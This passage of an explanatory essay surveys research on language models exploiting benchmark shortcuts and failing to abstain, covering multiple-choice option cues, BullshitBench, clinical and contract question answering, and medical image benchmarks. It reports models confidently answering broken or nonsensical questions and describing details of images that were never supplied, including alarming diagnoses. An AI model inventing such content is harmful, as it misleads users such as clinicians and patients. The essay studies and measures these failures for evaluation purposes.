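To study the models' strategies, the researchers classified 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC options from three models. Some relied on superficial cues, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed what the question was and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13%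 when it answered incorrectly.

A good guess at the question makes a correct answer more likely, so we would expect this difference if the models used their guesses. Still, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. That shows the reasoning is consistent with the answer, but not that it caused the answer. The models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training, although none of their guesses reproduced an original word for word.

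Other researchers are more worried about what multiple-choice scores measure. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* describes the reverse experiment, which hides the options and keeps the question, across 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. Reasoning models were particularly good at using the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. Making the wrong options harder to rule out did not reliably solve the problem.

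Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, tried to measure how much of a model's decision comes from the options alone. They take the model's two highest-scoring options, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and compare the scores with the question present and with the question blank. If *S* is the score, *Q* the question and *C* the set of options, then

$$\Delta_{\text{choice}} = S(C, x_1) - S(C, x_2)$$

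$$\Delta_{\text{question}} = \bigl[S(Q, C, x_1) - S(Q, C, x_2)\bigr] - \Delta_{\text{choice}}$$

A decision is called choice-sensitive if the winning option's lead without the question is larger than the amount the question adds to that lead. Among open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, 20–40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, and 50–60% were when the model only scored each option as a possible continuation of the text. Models trained to follow instructions were generally less choice-sensitive than their counterparts without that training.

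Cho and colleagues conclude that the options determine these decisions independently of the question, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one option leads by 2 points without the question and by 3 points with it. The decision is choice-sensitive because the 2-point lead is larger than the 1 point the question adds. But a different question might take 5 points off the lead and make the other option win. A model can strongly prefer an option in advance and still respond to the question, like the invented model that defaulted to Stanford University unless the question mentioned the Panthers.

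The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reconstructing a question from four options is a real skill, and a model that can do it doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the models that Balepur and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better with the question than without it. But a chemistry benchmark should measure knowledge of chemistry, which a model doesn't need if it can find the answer by spotting the odd one out. One ARC question asks which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer to another kitchen item, the model chose the glass bottle.

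The results for Super GPQA are the most troubling. Some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored only a little higher with the question than without it when they answered immediately. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. The questions may have been too hard to answer without reasoning, but in that case the models' scores for immediate answers still came largely from the answer options.

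The prompts told the models to choose an option using "any strategy necessary", which amounts to asking them to guess. These results therefore don't show that a model mistakes a missing question for a complete one. DrQA also had to guess, but its high confidence didn't reflect that.

### Whether models object to nonsense

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 20 language models recognise when they shouldn't give a definite answer. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or missing details. Questions with missing details, such as "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", are the most relevant here.

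Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even on mathematics and science, which make up much of that training. Carefully written developer instructions improved the results, so some of the failures came from models not being told that they could abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues still think that models' inability to reason about uncertainty is a fundamental problem that instructions don't fix.

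Peter Gostev of Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models, created a newer test called BullshitBench. Its 100 nonsense questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use real technical terms in sentences that sound reasonable. In one example in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the user asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards.

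Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every response. A response is green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some doubts but goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. The table shows some of the highest shares of green responses for different companies' models in early 2026.

| Model | Clearly rejected the question |
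|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version (xAI) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

All of these models could have objected, but several usually didn't. Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's score rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91%, but Google's fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores don't cover models these companies have released since.

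In several model families, reasoning made the results worse, as it did in AbstentionBench. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question can be answered. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the training.

### Disputes about the grading

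Ashita Orbis' critique *BullshitBench v2* examines 8,000 graded responses and argues that the benchmark combines noticing nonsense with refusing to go along with it. A model that recognises the problem but still gives the user something to act on gets a red grade. For example, all three judges gave red to a response in which Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it.

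Such cases were too few to change the overall results much. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" matched 194 of 3,242 red responses (6%). A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" matched about 25%, but those words were more common in red responses than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model noticed anything wrong. Regrading the 194 responses as amber would raise OpenAI's average grade from 0.769 to 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364.

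There is also a good argument for the strict grading. If someone asks about a nonexistent medical concept and receives a treatment plan based on it, a brief remark that the term is unusual may not protect them. Ashita Orbis accepts this argument but would prefer separate grades for noticing the problem and for communicating it.

The critique's second objection is that the grading penalises long answers, which might explain why reasoning seems to hurt. Reasoning shortened Claude's responses by an average of 47 characters and lengthened other models' responses by 155. Across 25 comparisons, the correlation between the change in length and the change in grade was −0.379, so length accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how reasoning affected the grades. Even that share may not reflect a bias in the grading, because a model that accepts a nonsensical premise has more to write about.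 Reasoning made Gemini 3 Pro's response to one legal question worse regardless of length. The model rejected the question in its opening sentence without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and answered it.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. They disagreed to some degree on 30% of responses, and a standard measure of their agreement fell just below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. The Claude judge showed the least favouritism, which matters because Anthropic's models lead the ranking. The critique, Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, also has a connection to Anthropic, as it describes itself as an afternoon's work with Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

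A more basic problem is that all 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would score 100%. Without sensible questions in the same style, the benchmark can't show whether a high score comes from good judgement or from a general readiness to object. SQuAD 2.0 avoids this problem by including answerable questions.

### Plausible nonsense and broken questions

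The font question and the reduced Tesla question are both nonsense, but they test different abilities. The font question is complete and grammatical but has no right answer, and recognising the problem requires knowing that fonts don't drive earnings. The reduced Tesla question, "Did", is obviously incomplete, even to someone who knows nothing about Tesla. It also comes from a real question, whose answer the model may be able to recover from the passage.

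The best response differs too. A model should reject the premise of the font question. If a user writes "Where Broncos practice Super Bowl", it should answer, because people often type like that and the meaning is clear. For "Where did practice Super?", it could ask which team the user means or give both teams' practice sites. If the question is only "did", the only sensible response is to ask what the user wants to know.

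A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. One that has learned to question false premises in finance might still answer "Colorado Springs experiments" when given a passage about Tesla and a question reduced to "did". Another might ask for clarification whenever a sentence is incomplete but accept any fluent question that uses the right jargon. BullshitBench shows that some models from early 2026 often answered meaningless questions when they were free to object. It doesn't measure how much a real question can be shortened before a model stops giving the original answer, or whether the model would mention that something was missing.

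### Running input reduction on a current model

Researchers could answer the question directly by adapting the 2018 experiment:

1. They write passages about invented people and events, with a question for each, and discard any question that the model answers correctly without the passage.
2. They tell the model to answer in words from the passage, whatever the question looks like, and run input reduction. Two answers count as the same if they name the same thing.
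3. They give the model the reduced questions again in an ordinary conversation, where it can object or ask for more information.
4. They repeat the third step with the full questions, with random fragments of the same length, and with no question at all.
5. They give people the same material and the same two sets of instructions.

Invented passages prevent the model from answering from memorised facts. The full questions would show whether the model objects to every question, and the random fragments would show how much the result depends on searching for words that still produce the correct answer.

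The third step should reuse the fragments from the second instead of starting a new search. If the search loop ran in ordinary conversation and counted an objection as a changed answer, it would keep only fragments the model happened not to object to, which would make the model look less attentive than it is.

Many companies don't give outsiders access to the gradients that Feng and colleagues used, but researchers can delete each word in turn. Reducing an 11-word question to nothing takes at most 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 shortened versions. Confidence is harder to measure. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final words depends on the reasoning it has just written, so it says little about whether the model would reach the same answer again. Researchers could instead ask each version 20 times and count how often the answer recurs, which takes 1,320 responses per question.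 If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

Twenty responses would therefore be enough to detect a large fall in confidence, such as DrQA's when "Where" was removed from the Broncos question, but not a change of one or two points. Ranking the less important words would require many more responses.

If, in conversation, the model gave the same answers to one- or two-word fragments as to the full questions, without mentioning the missing words, it would be behaving as DrQA did. If it gave those answers only when told to, and otherwise asked what the user meant, it could still guess but would have learned to recognise a broken question. An answer that begins "If you're asking what Tesla did with the money" should be counted separately, because the user can see which question the model is answering.

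## When a right answer from the wrong evidence becomes a wrong decision

*Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) opens with a patient's record that lists daily doses of 25 mg of hydrochlorothiazide, 50 mg of atenolol and 81 mg of aspirin. Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of atenolol, but dictation software drops the drug's name. The question becomes "What dose of was prescribed?", and the record contains three possible answers. A model that behaved as DrQA did on the Broncos question would return one of them with high confidence and no warning that the question was incomplete.

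Four things have to go wrong before this harms the patient:

1. The cue and the truth come apart. If the model always returns the first dose in the record, it is right about hydrochlorothiazide and wrong about atenolol.
2. The model follows the cue instead of asking which drug the nurse means.
3. Its confidence stays high, so the system doesn't flag the answer.
4. Nobody notices the mistake before acting on it.

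The probability of a wrong decision is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures having occurred. A high benchmark score provides little evidence about this risk, because the cue rarely leads to wrong answers on the benchmark.

### A thousand clinical queries

Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 queries, and 50 of them are missing a key term or contain a wrong one. Staff review an answer only if the model's confidence is below 0.8, and they correct every wrong answer they review. All the numbers in this table are invented.

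| | Intact queries | Damaged queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Model's answer is right | 912 | 20 | 932 |
| Model's answer is wrong | 38 | 30 | 68 |
| Answers reviewed | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Wrong answers caught | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 12 | 27 | 39 |

After review, 96.1% of the answers are right. But 27 of the 39 errors that reach a clinician come from the damaged queries, which make up 5% of the total.

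The model's confidence can also look trustworthy overall when most of its unreviewed answers to damaged queries are wrong. Of the 895 unreviewed answers, 856 are right (95.6%), so an average confidence of 0.95 would match their accuracy almost exactly. But only 18 of the 45 unreviewed answers to damaged queries are right (40%). The hospital would see this only if it counted the damaged queries separately.

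Raising the confidence threshold won't reliably catch damaged queries, because a model can be more confident on them than on the full question. A threshold of 0.8 would have flagged DrQA's answer to the full Tesla question but passed its answer to "did".

Checking the query itself could work better. If software detected 80% of the damaged queries and returned them to the user, about 5 of the 27 errors would remain, assuming it detected harmful and harmless cases at the same rate.

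### Clinical records

The record with the three doses comes from emrQA, a dataset of questions about clinical notes in a SQuAD-like format. Its questions were made by filling in templates written by experts, and its answers are lines from the notes. This makes word overlap an unusually reliable cue. Yue and colleagues sampled 50 questions from each of the dataset's two largest parts. The answer contained the question's key phrase for 96% of the questions sampled from one part and all of those from the other.

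Medical experts then wrote 50 new questions about notes from a different database. The table shows F1 for DrQA and for ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes.

| Test questions | DrQA | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original emrQA test set | 94.85 | 93.06 |
| 12 questions from emrQA templates, new notes | 71.62 | 73.12 |
| 21 paraphrased questions, new notes | 57.28 | 62.04 |
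| 17 entirely new questions, new notes | 35.35 | 48.79 |

The groups are small, and the notes and how answers were marked changed along with the questions, so the loss of word overlap can't account for the whole drop. But a hospital that installed such a model would face all these changes at once. The models are old, so the result is a historical example of how far a benchmark score can be from performance on new material.

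### Contracts

The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) applies the SQuAD format to commercial contracts. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal benchmarks, describes CUAD's 41 fixed questions as closer to prompts than to natural questions. Most have no answer in a given contract.

Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, examined a public RoBERTa model's answers to questions about 102 contracts. The model's thresholds were set to find 90% of the relevant passages. It found 82.2% of them but also returned text for 1,335 of the 2,938 unanswerable questions (45.4%). The low thresholds explain some of these errors, and Tekin did not test whether shortcuts caused the rest.

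A lawyer who reads every returned passage can discard the false alarms, though this takes time. A missed clause is harder to catch because reviewing the system's output won't reveal it. The system returned nothing about source-code escrow (leaving a program's code with a third party) because the contracts used to set its thresholds had no such clause. One test contract did, and the system missed all five relevant passages.

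Answering a fragment can also be useful. *Conversion of Legal Agreements into Smart Legal Contracts using NLP* (2022) describes giving the single word "deliverable" to a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0. The model returned a sentence from the contract that contained the answer, and adding question words made the answer more precise. Someone who types one word on purpose wants this behaviour, so a deployer can't simply block short queries.

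In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well current language models could work out a missing contract clause. They hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked six models to choose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. The models chose correctly 87% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman see this mainly as a strength that could help courts settle disputes over incomplete contracts.

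The errors were concentrated in unusual contracts. Accuracy was 93.6% when the hidden clause followed usual legal or commercial practice and 59.8% when it did not. This split is approximate because a language model did the sorting. In one contract that all six models got wrong, a licence holder could transfer its rights to anyone without asking the owner. The cue here is what such contracts normally provide, and it fails when the parties have deliberately agreed to something else.

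A second model would not be an independent check either, because all six models missed the same five contracts and chose the same wrong answer on two of them.

### When retrieval finds the wrong passage

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model. A failed search has much the same effect as a damaged question, because the model has to answer without information it needs.

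*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the one in France or the one in Texas. Adding a sentence about a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

Models abstained less often when they received passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop was appropriate, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

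The models also answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the passages were insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passages supplied one missing link or the question had only two possible answers. A system that refused whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. In medicine that loss may be acceptable, since nobody can trace such an answer to the patient's record.

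Later tests of small models found a related weakness. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes replacing the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong answer and adding four passages that don't contain the answer. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling a model to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. A careful person who didn't already know the answer would also be fooled, so this failure is weak evidence that the models took a shortcut, but it is a reason to check the documents.

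### Medical questions without the image

Four language models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. Several groups have investigated how much such scores depend on shortcuts, mostly by removing images from questions that include them.

Removing an image resembles deleting question words, but it is a different test. The researchers remove the whole image, whereas input reduction searches for deletions that preserve the answer. The researchers also leave the written question intact, and it often describes the patient's symptoms, which can be legitimate evidence for a diagnosis.

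Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on picture quizzes from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Clinicians helped select 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. For another 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

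| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM, with image | 80.89% | 79.95% |
| NEJM, image removed | 67.56% | 65.01% |
| JAMA, with image | 86.59% | 84.84% |
| JAMA, image removed | 82.91% | 74.93% |
| 175 image-dependent questions, with image | 66.28% | 67.42% |
| 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | 37.71% | 37.14% |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| 40 questions, image swapped | 51.7% | 47.5% |

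When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options in the 175 questions with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the score expected from random guessing. Its earlier advantage over guessing had apparently come from the original set of options, or from having seen the published questions in training.

The image swap resembles replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers". Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to learned associations between images and answers. But a model that only matched images to diagnoses would have switched to the diagnosis for the new image, so the wording or a memory of the original question may have led the models to keep the old answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Both models still chose the new answer about half the time, which would be very unlikely if they had ignored the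 image.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions on 20 subjects, each referring to an image that they did not give the models. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions like those often used in benchmarks, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

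They also ran four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer. But this ratio, the mirage score, doesn't correct for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so if a model scores 80% on it with images, tossing a coin would give a mirage score of 50/80, or about 63%.

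The average also hides differences between models. On a benchmark of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, Asadi and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% correctly without images and 77.8% with them. Its mirage score is therefore only 49%, compared with 67% for GPT-5.1 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a further experiment, similar to DrQA's training on SQuAD, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on hundreds of thousands of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contain cues that a model can learn from enough examples.

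The invented images could do more damage than the inflated scores. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from skin photographs, heart traces and other images that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than normal results. Its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a system like this could produce an alarming diagnosis without an image.

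### Removing the shortcuts from medical benchmarks

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that models use. Across six medical benchmarks, 13 versions of open models averaged 62.63% accuracy with the full input, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the answer options. The researchers then edited the options while keeping the correct answer the same. In 306 questions where the correct option had been noticeably longer or more specific than the others, making the options more alike lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points, which is direct evidence that the models had used the difference.

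They also assembled 1,000 questions chosen or edited to block shortcuts. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.21% on this set, but accuracy with the full input was only 26.59%. Random guessing would score much higher than 5.21%, so the selection seems to have favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. Reviewers also examined a sample of 70 errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data. The low full-input score therefore doesn't measure how well the models interpret medical images.

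Asadi and colleagues filtered benchmarks in a way that has the same difficulty. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Even if all three had guessed independently among five options, this would have removed

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of the questions. On a microscopy benchmark it removed 77%, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved in the filtering.

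### When the familiar answer is missing

Written questions are closer to SQuAD. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right choice for 68 of them. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

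| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% |

The patient's case was the same in both versions, so a model that had worked out the answer should have detected that it was missing from the list. Many errors suggest that the models had been choosing the most familiar or plausible option. The two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* notes that the study left out newer reasoning models such as GPT-5, which might do better.

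The study did not include doctors for comparison, and they might also hesitate to reject three plausible treatments. The edit also tests something different from deleting question words, because it keeps all the information about the patient.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report a closer equivalent in *ReMedQA*. When they hid the medical question and showed only the four answer options, some large models scored above 50%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. As in other tests of this kind, the models may still use the question when they can see it.

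### Why confidence checks miss these errors

In the hospital example, the errors pass because the model is confident in them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this problem by inventing 20,000 people with birthplaces, universities and employers. They made each surname predict an attribute with a strength *ρ*. With probability *ρ* the attribute matched the surname, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. If there are *K* possible values, the chance of a match is

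$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K}$$

With *ρ* at 0.9 and ten possible cities, this comes to 0.91. A model that used only a person's surname could therefore predict the city with a confidence of 0.91 and be perfectly calibrated. But it would assign the same confidence to the 9% of predictions that were wrong, so no confidence threshold could separate them from the correct ones.

The researchers trained small language models on these profiles and tried several ways of detecting invented answers, including measures of the models' uncertainty and classifiers applied to their internal states. All became less effective as *ρ* increased, as did training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Larger models did no better.

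The researchers tested existing models, including GPT-5, on a benchmark of short factual questions. They estimated how strong an association was from how often the names in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. On two open models, most detection methods were barely better than chance where the association was strongest.

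Shared articles are only a rough measure of a spurious cue, because names that often appear together may be connected by a true and well-known fact. The GPT-5 results also cover only the model's self-rated confidence and consistency. Still, they are a reason to doubt that repeating a question will expose a mistake a model makes for the same reason every time.

Joren and colleagues got better results by also checking the input. They used a second model to classify whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question, and combined its output with the first model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though it made no difference for one combination of model and dataset.

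### Reasons to expect less harm

A shortcut on a benchmark does not necessarily cause failures in practice. A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5 scored almost 29 points higher on the 175 image-dependent questions when it saw the images, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. Some cues are also sound medical evidence. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a cough and fever instead of the X-ray, but a doctor would consider those symptoms too.

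GPT-4o often refused to answer the image-dependent questions when the images were removed, so it scored only 3.4%. That is a better result for a patient than GPT-5's 37.71%, but a benchmark that gives no credit for abstention ranks GPT-4o lower. GPT-4o abstained less on the JAMA quiz, where removing the images lowered its score by only one point.

Human reviewers may catch many of the remaining errors. Bedi and colleagues recommend limiting language models to supporting roles under human oversight, but they did not test how well oversight works. Reviewers can be misled by the same cues as the model. In a smaller experiment by Arbel and Hoffman, experienced lawyers did worse than students and laypeople on one contract, and most of those who got it wrong chose the industry's customary arrangement. Reviewers also need to see the original input, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable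 difference between models' explanations of real images and of missing ones.

None of these studies traces an injury or financial loss to this failure. They tested models on benchmarks and on collected documents, and Asadi and colleagues describe harm to patients as a risk. Establishing a real case would require a record of exactly what the model received, because the answer alone may not show that the question was incomplete.

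### Tests for a deployer

A hospital or law firm can measure the risk on its own documents by deleting or swapping the key term in a question and seeing whether the answer changes. For the patient with three prescriptions, the tests could look like this:

| Change | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | What dose of atenolol was prescribed? | 50 mg |
| Swap the drug | What dose of aspirin was prescribed? | 81 mg |
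| Delete the drug | What dose of was prescribed? | Ask which drug |
| Name a drug that isn't in the record | What dose of warfarin was prescribed? | Report that the record doesn't mention it |
| Reword the question | How much atenolol should the patient take? | 50 mg |

The rewording tests whether the model also changes its answer when it shouldn't. Other tests could imitate a failed upload or search by removing the record or an attached image, or by substituting another patient's record. Each test should run through the whole system, including the confidence threshold and the reviewers, so that the deployer can count the wrong answers that would reach a user.

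A few successes don't show that failures are rare. Tekin's model correctly returned nothing for all 19 contracts that had no governing-law clause, but its true error rate on such contracts could plausibly be as high as 16.8%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a deployer needs about 300 tests without a failure, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.
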